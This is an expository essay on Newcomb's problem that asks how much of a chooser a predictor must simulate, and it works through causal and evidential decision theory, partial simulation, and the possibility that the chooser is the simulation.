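# Predicting a choice by simulating only the part of a mind that makes it

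## Newcomb's problem and what it means to simulate a chooser

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose, given what they believe and want. Several of its best-known problems involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the chooser makes the choice. Philosophers often explain the predictor's success by supposing that it simulates the chooser, and some add that a chooser who knows this cannot be sure of not being the simulation. Both ideas depend on how much of the chooser the predictor has to simulate. It might have to simulate every passing thought, or only the part of the mind that makes the choice, or it might need only a statistic about people of the same age.

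The standard setting is Newcomb's problem. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast.

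| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). His predictor is a being, perhaps from another planet, that has never to your knowledge been wrong about you. The problem reached a wider public through Scientific American, where Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Thirteen writers thought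 the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed some way of cheating. Professionals have not reached a consensus either after fifty-seven years of debate, according to the statistician Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

A few conditions keep the problem from becoming an easier one. Neal gives the chooser ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so nothing the chooser thinks during that time can affect the prediction. The chooser cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees a random choice, such as one made by coin toss. Neal sees no good reason for that restriction, but it seldom matters here because the usual arguments all lead to a definite choice.

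### Two theories, two answers

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The contents of the opaque box are fixed before the choice, so nothing the chooser does can change them. Let p be the chooser's probability that the box holds the million. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, because it does better whether or not the million is there.

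Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. Its calculation uses the probability of a full box given each act. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, and assume that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Someone who one-boxes finds the million with probability R. Someone who two-boxes finds it only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − R, and collects the $1,000 either way. The expected values are:

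- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is worth more when R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. If the predictor only tosses a coin (R = 0.5), one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

So a predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is enough to make the two theories favour different choices. The threshold accuracy is one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, EDT would favour one-boxing above an accuracy of 0.55. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows more generally that any predictor better than blind guessing makes one-boxing the evidential choice, provided the large prize is big enough relative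 to the small one.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, although the expected value under EDT is then $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would choose, and points out that later writers commonly describe a predictor with 90% accuracy. Neal adds that R has to be the accuracy the chooser should expect in their own case, given everything they know about themselves. A predictor that is right about nine people in ten might be hopeless at predicting former intelligence officers, so an officer who suspects this cannot simply use 0.9 for R.

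The numbers reflect a disagreement about when dominance is a safe guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where it fails. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Nozick, in Gardner's column, offered a case in favor of dominance. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also produces a taste for scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he decides on baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career does not affect who his father is.

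Two-boxers hold that Newcomb's problem is like the gene case, because the choice is a sign of what is in the box but has no influence on it. Many one-boxers reply that one-boxers get the million, and causal theorists answer that the problem happens to reward irrationality. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject that answer, arguing that the predictor pays for the act it foresees, however the chooser arrives at it. Under their theory (FDT), you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is computed. They also deny that the problem is like the gene case, since a predictor, unlike a gene, builds a model of the agent and reasons about it.

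A causal theorist can grant that you would do well to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines you, and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place. The ex ante optimal policy is the rule of choice that an agent would want to be bound by before the problem begins. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, take that policy to be one-boxing, with the caveat that if the predictor works from your DNA at birth, no commitment you make later in life can change its forecast, so a causal theorist planning at the age of thirty would still plan to take both boxes. The way the predictor works can therefore affect what a causal theorist plans to do, even when the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

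### Four ways to predict a choice

The original problem barely specifies the predictor's method. In Gardner's column, Nozick suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain, or God. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor that uses a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. The method doesn't affect the calculations above as long as R is the same, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wonders whether they might be a simulation the predictor is running.

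To see how far the methods differ, suppose you want to predict what tip a friend will leave on a $43 restaurant bill.

You could, in principle, model her whole evening, including the wine, the slow service, her memory of a year as a waitress and the moment she reaches for her purse. Then you would see what the modelled friend puts on the table. This is a full simulation, a model that runs all of a person's thoughts during the deliberation, in a modelled environment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds that a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem must do this, because whoever can foresee that choice can foresee anything else about you. Neal argues more narrowly that nearly perfect prediction of human choosers would require simulating their thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and may remain so.

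If your friend always tips 20 percent, rounded up to the next dollar, you can predict her tip by applying the rule yourself. Twenty percent of $43 is $8.60, so she will leave $9. You don't need to model anything else about her. The rule is her decision procedure, the part of an agent that turns a description of a choice into a choice. A model that runs only the parts of a person on which the choice depends is a partial simulation. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares stresses how much smaller this part can be than the whole mind. He notes that in real life it is far easier to find someone who can tell how you will play a simple game than someone who can tell what picture you will draw. The size of this part varies from person to person, and a friend who tips according to her mood has no such compact rule.

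You can also reason about the procedure without running it. For example, you can tell that the tip will be a whole number of dollars without knowing the bill, because the rule always rounds up. Soares counts accurate reasoning about a decision procedure as a way of instantiating it "in the relevant sense", and if he is right, it makes little difference whether you run the procedure or reason about it. The restaurant example gives some reason to doubt this. Someone who concludes that the tip will be in whole dollars has not calculated 20 percent of anything, and it is hard to find the friend's calculation anywhere in their reasoning.

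Lastly, you might know nothing about how your friend thinks and go by where she grew up. If people from her country rarely tip, you predict a small tip or none. Age, birthplace and DNA are correlates of the choice, meaning that they tend to go along with it and the predictor can read them off without representing any deliberation. Neal believes that sorting people into categories would make a real, moderately accurate Newcomb predictor possible with existing technology.

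A predictor's track record alone does not show which method it uses. A predictor that is right nine times in ten could be simulating minds, applying rules or consulting a table of birthplaces. A chooser who knows only R may have to assign some probability to each of several methods, including some that contain nothing resembling a person.

### Being the model

Most arguments about simulated choosers rely on functionalism to answer whether a computer model of a person could have a mind. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how states are organised and what they do, not on what they are made of. A kitchen timer can run on a spring or a chip, and either is a timer because you can set it, it counts down and then it rings. Functionalists think of pain in a similar way, as the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and the wish for it to stop, whether it occurs in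 neurons or circuits. Neal argues that, on this view, a simulation of someone's thoughts would be conscious, and its experience would be indistinguishable from the real person's.

For a functionalist, something can give the same answer as you without being a mind like yours, because its internal organisation also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design and still agree on every sum. Cooper and colleagues suggest a looser standard, under which you should perhaps treat something as an exact copy of yourself if you believe it will act exactly as you do, even when the predictor does not literally simulate you. They are right to be tentative, because a forecast written on a slip of paper can match your choice perfectly without being a mind like yours.

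Self-locating belief is belief about which of several possible beings or moments you are. If you wake on a night train at a dark platform, with a complete timetable but a stopped watch, you may know the whole route and that you are at one of two stations, but not which one. If the train waits forty minutes at the first station and ten at the second, and you were equally likely to wake at any minute of the two stops, you should be four-fifths confident that you are at the first. A chooser whose predictor ran a full simulation may be in a similar position. The simulated and real deliberations are identical from the inside, and the chooser has to judge which one they are in. This judgement affects what they should do, because a choice made inside the simulation causally affects what goes into the opaque box.

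For any predictor, we need to ask what it runs, whether the chooser could be that thing, and what the chooser should do. For a follower of EDT, the third answer depends on R, and the first two matter mainly as evidence about whether R applies to this particular chooser. For a follower of CDT, the first two can change the decision. If the chooser could not be anything the predictor ran, the dominance argument holds and taking both boxes is the better choice. If the chooser could be, the dominance argument no longer settles the choice, which then depends on how likely it is that this deliberation is the simulated one and on whether a simulated chooser would care how much money the real one gets.

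## A chooser who decides by an old friend's name: how much of the mind must be copied

Aaronson claims that a Newcomb predictor must be able to foresee everything about you, because you could base your choice on an obscure memory. For example, you could decide to take one box if the name of some childhood friend has an odd number of letters, and both if it has an even number. A predictor that reliably gets your choice right would then need to know about the friend. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives this example in a few lines, but the argument goes back to a longer story in a 2005 post on his blog. In the post, your mind wanders to a camp counsellor called Andrew, who once scolded you for hiding candy bars under the bed. You associate opening one box with the word "odd", so you count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", get 27, and take one box.

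### From one choice to a whole mind

The argument has five steps:

1. You can base the choice on anything about yourself, such as a memory, a mood or a passing thought.
2. A reliable predictor gets the choice right whatever you base it on.
3. So a reliable predictor could work out anything else about you.
4. Anything that can predict all of your behaviour is a copy of you.
5. So a reliable predictor contains a copy of you.

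Aaronson then infers that you might be the copy, but that inference is no stronger than the argument that a copy exists.

Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", a term adapted from computer science. A problem is complete for a class of problems when a solution to it would let you solve every other problem in the class. When a reader of the blog doubted that the prediction was so demanding, he compared it with the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. With a general method for that task, you could also find out whether a program ever prints a 7. You would rewrite the program so that it stops if it prints a 7 and otherwise runs forever, then apply the method to the rewritten program. Choosing boxes by the friend's name similarly turns a question about your memory into a question about boxes.

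A Newcomb predictor has a narrower task than a solution to the halting problem, which has to work for every program, including the rewritten ones. The predictor only has to be right about the way you actually decide, not the countless other ways you could have decided. You don't need to solve the halting problem to see that a program consisting of the single instruction "stop" will stop. Similarly, if you are going to take one box because you have always thought two-boxers greedy, the predictor can ignore your memories of childhood friends.

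Aaronson's predictor has played the game hundreds of times without a mistake, but this doesn't show that it can predict every way of choosing. One commenter on the blog argued that hundreds of successes support a success rate of at least 99% but are no evidence for a rate above 99.9%. The record also covers only the methods that earlier players used, so if none of them counted letters, it contains no direct evidence about people who do.

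Someone who decides by counting the letters in an old friend's name may still be easy to predict. Suppose you always meant to use the name of the boy who sat next to you in first grade. A predictor who knew this could look up his name in the class register and count the letters, without modelling any of your thoughts. The prediction gets hard when nobody can tell beforehand which name will come to mind, because the predictor then has to follow the train of thought that leads to it. This is why the candy bars are a better example than the friend.

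Predicting your choice may not require copying all of you. In 2005 Aaronson defined "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior", arguing that a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. In the later essay, Aaronson imagines two entities that respond to every situation exactly as you would, and asks what could justify calling one the real you and the other a mere model. But a Newcomb predictor has to match you in only one situation. A commenter called Wolfgang objected on the day the post appeared that the predictor needs to predict only which boxes you take, and that perhaps only a small part of your brain affects that choice.

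Another commenter doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a choice on any arbitrary aspect of their experience. Aaronson replied by restating the claim: the predictor must be able to foresee the boxes and whatever else, in you or your surroundings, might affect your choice. It therefore contains another instance of you, at least at the moment of choosing. This version is weaker than step 5 and more plausible, and it makes the size of the copy depend on how you choose.

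The relevant facts need not be inside your head. You could ask friends for advice, and the predictor might then have to model the friends as well. You could also toss a coin, and no copy of your mind contains the result of the toss. Aaronson answers that the predictor can do without the result if it knows the odds. Say you take one box with probability p, and the predictor independently fills the opaque box with the same probability. Your expected winnings, adding up the cases, are:

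1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This is largest when p = 1. Tossing a fair coin is worth $500,500 and settled one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so making yourself unpredictable costs about half a million dollars. Counting letters costs the same against a predictor that knows your rule but not the name, because it can predict the result no better than a coin toss. Causal theorists would reject this calculation, but they don't recommend counting letters either.

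### Good replicas and poor ones

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, has a more relaxed view of what a copy must be. He treats simulation as the best example of a predictive process. A predictor can find out whether Lewis will take the thousand by putting a replica of him in a replica of his situation and seeing what it does. An atom-for-atom duplicate would work, and so might a working scale model at 1:148, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. The most reliable replica matches him perfectly "in the respects relevant to my decision" and doesn't have to match him in any others. Even a poor replica may have some predictive power.

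The threshold accuracy of 0.5005 also applies to replicas, even if their accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. Lewis shows that only the average of the two accuracies matters. Let a be your probability that the prediction is right if you take the thousand, and b your probability that it is right if you leave it. Leaving it is worth b × $1,000,000, and taking it is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So leaving it has the higher evidential value when a + b > 1.001, which means an average above 0.5005. A replica that is right about 90% of two-boxers and only 15% of one-boxers has an average accuracy of 0.525, so evidential decision theory favours leaving the thousand, which is worth $150,000, over taking it, which is worth $101,000.

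Lewis says the easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. He imagines two prisoners who may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. It is also Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictive process. The other prisoner may reason about the $1,000 much as you do, even if they know nothing about your childhood.

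Lewis would take the thousand however exact the replica was, for the causal theorist's usual reason. He uses replicas to explain how a prediction could succeed, not to argue for one-boxing. He also leaves open which respects are "relevant", and Aaronson's argument depends on which ones are.

### Cannonballs, code and chess

*Omega lies*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, began with the question of whether a predictor that simulates you has to tell the simulation something false. One participant then claimed that predicting you perfectly requires simulating you, or at least every component involved in the decision.

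Others disagreed. One wrote that you can see where a cannonball will land without simulating it. The reply was that you would need the muzzle velocity, the angle and the elevation of the gun, and for more accuracy the shape of the ball and the weather. You would need these to find the exact spot, but the predictor only wants to know whether you will take one box or two. That is more like asking whether the ball will land east or west of the gun, and you need hardly any model to answer that if the ball is flying east.

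A question with only two possible answers can still be hard. The same thread mentions the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape with intricate detail at every scale. Finding out whether a point near its edge belongs to the set can take a great deal of calculation. The cannonball's direction is easy to predict because it barely depends on the details of its flight. A choice in Newcomb's problem is easy to predict only if it, too, barely depends on the details of the chooser's thinking.

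Another participant wrote a short computer function that runs a number through nested loops of arithmetic but always returns 42. A programmer can see the result without running the loops. The defender of simulation replied that the function is equivalent to one that simply returns 42, so the programmer has modelled everything relevant. This reply preserves the principle but makes it much less interesting. If the relevant part of the function can be one line, the relevant part of a person may also be small, and a model of it need not repeat anything the person goes through while choosing.

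The chess example is about accuracy. The less someone knows about chess, the more confident you can be that they will lose to a grandmaster, even without modelling any moves. The defender responded by asking for a perfect forecast of every game in an unimaginably long series, which would require the model to include everything that could cause an upset. They also pointed out that people's answers to Newcomb's problem are less lopsided than the results of games between a novice and a grandmaster. Both points are fair, but the defender granted that a rough model is good enough unless you allow almost no errors. Only versions of Newcomb's problem that stipulate a perfect predictor require that much accuracy.

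The defender still holds that a perfect prediction must capture every component that can change the outcome, "if only in their maximally compressed form". This is hard to deny for a predictor that must be right in every circumstance. If it leaves out something that would change your choice, it will be wrong in some of the cases where that thing matters. But compression can discard the workings and keep the result, as with the function that returns 42. Whoever sets the problem also partly decides what counts as the outcome. The participants disagreed about whether a perfect predictor must foresee a heart attack that strikes before you can choose. It doesn't have to if it only needs to predict what you will do should you play.

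### An agent made of 41 bits

A toy agent makes the idea of a decision-relevant part exact. Its whole state is 41 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a fixed rule turns them into a choice of one box or two. A bit is pivotal in a given state if flipping it alone would change the choice, and its influence is the fraction of all states in which it is pivotal (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*).

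The decision-relevant part of the agent is the set of bits with an influence above zero. A predictor that reads all of these bits can always work out the choice, because the other bits never affect it. If the predictor misses one of them, some possible states that lead to different choices will be indistinguishable to it.

Suppose the agent follows a parity rule, taking one box when the number of 1s is odd. Choosing by whether a name has an odd or even number of letters is a rule of this kind, since adding or removing one letter changes the choice. Flipping any bit also changes the choice, so every bit is pivotal in every state. If a predictor sees 40 bits and misses one, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the predictor is right half the time, no better than if it had seen nothing.

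Now suppose the agent takes one box when most of its bits are 1s. The missing bit matters only if the other 40 split evenly, 20 against 20. The number of ways to choose 20 bits out of 40 is 137,846,528,820, and 40 bits have 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 possible states, so the chance of an even split is:

137,846,528,820 / 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 12.5%

In those cases the predictor has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it errs in about 6.3% of all cases, an accuracy of about 93.7%. The same counting gives its accuracy when it sees fewer bits and predicts the choice that most of them favor.

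| Bits the predictor sees | Accuracy if the choice is by majority | Accuracy if the choice is by parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 21 | 75.8% | 50% |
| 40 | 93.7% | 50% |
| 41 | 100% | 100% |

The decision-relevant part is all 41 bits under both rules, so a perfect predictor has to see all of them. To pass Lewis's threshold of 50.05%, a predictor needs only one bit of the majority agent but all 41 bits of the parity agent. The defender in the chess argument was right about perfect prediction, but a fallible predictor may need only a small fragment of the relevant part.

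Adding up the influences of all the bits gives the average number of bits that are pivotal at once, as *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) explains. That number is 41 for the parity agent and about 5.1 for the majority agent. It is 1 for an agent that follows one fixed bit and ignores the rest, as someone with a settled habit might. The mathematician Ehud Friedgut proved that when the total is small, a rule that looks at only a few bits gives nearly the same results. So if few of your features matter to your choices on average, a predictor can do well using only a few of them. Real people's features are also correlated, unlike the toy agent's, which makes people easier to predict because a predictor that has missed one fact about you can often guess it from the others.

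### Cutting a program down

Programmers face a practical version of the same problem when they want to know which lines of a long program affect some result. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) describes how to reduce a program to a smaller one, called a slice, that still produces a chosen part of the original's behaviour. A partial simulation of a chooser would be something like a slice of a mind that preserves the choice of boxes.

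Laurence, Danicic and Hierons (2017), in *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas*, distinguish slices that must work for every input from dynamic slices, which must work only when the program follows one particular path and so can be smaller. If 30 of the majority agent's bits are 1s, for example, any 21 of those settle the choice on this occasion, and the other 20 bits can be anything. Many different sets of 21 would do, and Laurence and colleagues prove that a program may likewise have more than one minimal dynamic slice. If minds are like this, there may be no single answer to which part of you made a particular choice, even if there is an answer to which parts could ever affect it.

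Slicing also shows how hard it can be to find the relevant part. Weiser notes that no general procedure can always find a minimal slice, and practical methods only approximate one. They track which statements depend on which, but not what the statements compute. One example program in Laurence and colleagues' paper sets u to 1, then sets v to u + 1 if w is greater than 1 and to 2 otherwise. Either way v is 2, but a method that only tracks dependences keeps the whole program, because v seems to depend on both u and w.

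A predictor with a perfect scan of your brain might also be unable to tell what it can safely leave out, so simulating all of it might be simpler. Aaronson points out that predicting another agent takes only slightly more computing power than the agent uses, and he says the real obstacle is getting the necessary information about the agent. So a predictor might make a full copy of you for convenience, even if your choice depended on very little of your brain.

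### Choosers who could and choosers who do

You could base the choice on almost anything in your mind, such as a childhood friend's name. A predictor that must be right whatever you base the choice on therefore needs access to all of that material. It may need less to predict the choice you actually make, or the choices of most people.

Some evidence suggests that people are worse at being unpredictable than the argument assumes. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G or H key in any order and tried to guess each key in advance. It looked only at which key the person had tended to press after the same short run of keys, and it was right about 70% of the time. The players could have used memories of camp counsellors and old friends to choose their keys, but evidently they mostly fell into patterns. The figure doesn't carry over directly to Newcomb's problem, where the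 chooser acts once and after long thought, but the program achieved it without any model of a mind.

Thinking for a long time may even make a chooser easier to predict. Causal and evidential decision theory each recommend a definite act, whatever your friend was called, so a convinced follower of either theory doesn't need the name to decide. Soares argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that a reasoner can deliberately keep personal detail out of the choice. Similarly, Wolfgang wrote on Aaronson's blog that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would need to check only whether you knew it and accepted it.

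People who can't make up their minds are harder to predict. The majority agent is split 21 to 20 in about a quarter of its possible states, and in those states flipping any one of the 21 bits on the winning side would change the choice. Someone so evenly torn between the boxes might be swayed by a remark at breakfast or a memory of summer camp, without having decided to let such things affect the choice. To predict what that person will do, a predictor may need something close to the copy that Aaronson describes.

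## A predictor that runs the chooser's every thought

Suppose the predictor makes such a copy and runs it through the choice before you reach the boxes. If the copy is conscious, as functionalism implies, you might be the copy. If you are, your choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box. This possibility gives you an ordinary causal reason to take one box, without backward causation.

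Several people thought of this argument independently. Neal (2006) reports in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he wrote a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson dates his version to around 2002 and posted it on his blog in November 2005, a month before a blogger called Count Iblis posted something similar. A mathematics student worked it out again, after searching for it and finding nothing, and wrote the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. The 2026 paper has the most detailed treatment. In it, Neal finds it strange that philosophers, including Lewis, have described the predictor as simulating the chooser without noticing that the chooser might then be the simulation.

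### From the scan to the real choice

In Neal's version, the predictor works as follows:

1. You enter an examination room, where the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail.
2. The predictor builds a computer model of you, inside a model of the room where you will later deliberate.
3. The simulated you thinks about the problem and chooses. The computer runs faster than your brain, so this finishes before you have started deliberating.
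4. The predictor puts the million in the real opaque box if the simulated you took one box, and leaves it empty otherwise.
5. You enter the real deliberation room, think, and choose.

If the computer is too slow, the predictor could instead slow down time for you on your way to the second room, for example with a strong gravitational field. Neal points out that physics allows this, although it is hopelessly impractical. The deliberation room must also be cut off from the outside world, because a phone call the predictor didn't foresee could change your mind.

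The simulated chooser has to believe that the predictor has already filled the boxes, even though it hasn't. Otherwise you and the simulation would be thinking about different problems. You also can't test whether you are the simulation. In Aaronson's post, you try to prove that you are real by pinching yourself, but your simulated double does the same.

The difference might show after the choice is made. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated you would find in the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation at that point. Neither answer affects the prediction, because the predictor already knows the choice by then.

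A flaw that appears earlier is more serious. Suppose the clock in the simulated room runs backwards, and you know that clocks in real rooms don't. Your best policy is to take one box if you see the clock running backwards and both if you don't. The real you then collects $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong. So to be accurate, a predictor has to make the simulation convincing, at least to choosers who would exploit a flaw.

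### Why nearly perfect prediction might need this

Neal argues that a predictor can't reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 without simulating the chooser's every thought. It could sort people by more and more attributes, eventually including the strengths of individual synapses. But nobody else has your synapses, so data about how other people chose would no longer help. The predictor would need to know how a brain with those synapses works and then work out what it does. Some people are also so undecided that a stray memory, or a pencil breaking in the middle of a calculation, could change their choice.

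This argument's strength depends on how many such people there are. Suppose one participant in a hundred is so undecided that, without a simulation, the predictor can only guess. Even if it is right about everyone else, it will be wrong about half of these people, so its accuracy will be 99.5%. It could reach 99.99% without simulating anyone only if at most one participant in 5,000 were this undecided. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but it seems likely to be higher, because the problem has divided people for decades.

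Physics may rule out the simulation as well. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original, so a perfect copy of a person is impossible even in principle. In a classical world, by contrast, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing you, and calculate what would happen next.

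An imperfect copy might be good enough if thought depends only on coarse features of the brain that the predictor can measure safely. Neal says no one currently knows whether it does. Aaronson believes the brain's computation is classical, but he takes seriously the possibility that the brain amplifies microscopic quantum events enough to affect what we do. Neal guesses that a predictor could create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people this being would often choose differently. He nevertheless assumes an almost perfect simulation to ask what you should do if you faced one.

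### What one box is worth

Assume for now that the simulated chooser wants the real one to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real chooser receives in each case.

| | You are real, and the simulated you took one box | You are real, and the simulated you took two | You are simulated, and the real you will take one box | You are simulated, and the real you will take two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
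| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is $1,000 better if you are real, but $1,000,000 worse if you are simulated. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, since there is one chooser of each kind and nothing you know or decide is evidence about which you are. For causal decision theory, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

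½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The accuracy R doesn't appear in this calculation because the advantage of one-boxing is the same whatever the other chooser does. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes even odds on the other chooser's decision, which makes one-boxing worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. Other odds would change both values but not the difference between them.

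The argument also works with probabilities well below one half. If s is your probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, or s > 1/1,001. A causal theorist who sees even a 1% chance of being the simulation should take one box.

The advantage is independent of R only if the predictor's errors come from the simulation choosing differently from you. Neal mentions in a footnote that errors could also come from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. If the assistant makes this mistake at random one time in ten, taking one box in the simulation raises the chance of the million from 10% to 90%, rather than from 0% to 100%. The causal advantage is then half of $800,000 minus half of $1,000, or $399,500.

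Evidential decision theory also takes account of what your choice tells you about the other chooser, who acts as you do with probability R. Weighting the amounts in the table accordingly gives:

- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + ½ × (1 − R) × $1,001,000
- two-boxing: R × $1,000 + ½ × (1 − R) × $1,001,000

The difference is $999,000 × R. At R = 0.9999 it is about $998,900, or nearly twice the causal figure.

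To see where the extra money comes from, start with your own choice, which is worth $499,500 on average. The other chooser's decision to take one box is worth the same amount, because you are equally likely to be in either position. If you take one box, the probability that the other does too is R, and if you take both, it is 1 − R. Your choice therefore shifts that probability by 2R − 1, and the total is:

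$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R

Causal decision theory counts only the first term, since you don't cause the other chooser to do anything. The two theories agree when R = 0.5, because your choice is then no evidence about the other chooser's. At that accuracy, evidential decision theory favours two-boxing by $1,000 in the original problem, but one-boxing by $499,500 here.

Neal uses this result against the evidential theory. Many people find one-boxing most compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong, and treat this as a reason to reject causal decision theory. If only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts can be that accurate, causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing, and the intuition doesn't favour either theory. Neal also calls functional decision theory "superfluous" in this case, since it was meant to justify one-boxing where causal decision theory could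 not.

Someone could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser is supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty. Neal is content with either answer. He thinks that if the objection is right, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, so there is no such case on which the theories differ.

Nozick also argued for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into them. Whatever the friend saw, they would want you to take both. Neal replied in 2006 that you may be in a simulation that leaves out the friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise you to take one box. Neal seems right about the advice if the friend is as unsure as you are about being real. But a friend who somehow knew that the boxes were real would still tell you to take both.

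### A simulated chooser who doesn't care

The simulated chooser never gets to spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch off the simulation soon after the choice. It is therefore unclear why this chooser should want to make someone else rich.

If, as a simulation, you wouldn't care about the real chooser, nothing you did would matter to you, so you should choose as if you were real. Causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking one, as in the original problem. The possibility that you are the simulation no longer gives a causal theorist a reason to take only one.

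Earlier versions of the argument mostly avoided the problem by assuming that the simulated chooser cares what the real one earns. In the comments on the 2005 post, Aaronson said that your goal "by assumption" is still to maximise what the real you earns. The 2013 essay describes the two choosers as "tethered together" with common interests. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that this might be where the theory fails, but adds that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would at least want to build in such a concern.

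Neal gives two reasons to reject indifference. The simulated chooser has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that it isn't the real one, so a complete lack of sympathy would be bizarre. He also doubts that indifference is coherent, because it requires you to care about "me" in a way that excludes people who closely resemble you. But who you are changes from minute to minute, so by the same standard you would not care about your future self. All the effects of a decision lie in the future, so such an egoist would have no reason to decide anything.

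The charge of incoherence seems too strong. An egoist might save for retirement because the pensioner will develop from the person they are now, not because the two are alike. The real chooser doesn't develop from the simulated one, since both develop from the person who sat in the examination room. A simulated chooser who cares only about their own later selves can therefore plan for the future and still be indifferent to the real chooser. Neal also stipulates that participants in Newcomb's problem don't care what other participants receive, so he needs the real and simulated choosers not to count as "other" to each other.

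But the indifference would have to be almost complete. Suppose that, as a simulation, you would value a dollar for the real chooser at a fraction c of a dollar for yourself. One-boxing then has the higher causal value when ½ × c × $1,000,000 is more than ½ × $1,000, or when c is greater than 0.001. Most people would probably care that much about a stranger, let alone about someone with their own memories and family.

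You may not need any sympathy for the real chooser. Neal suggested in 2006 that you might have planned to give the money to charity. If you want the money to pay for malaria nets, learning that you are the simulation wouldn't make you want this any less, because the people who would sleep under the nets would still be real.

A causal theorist whose simulation wouldn't care about the real chooser also ends up with less money. The simulation takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the theorist gets $1,000. A causal theorist whose simulation would care gets $1,000,000. So before the scan, even a selfish person has reason to want to be someone whose simulation would care.

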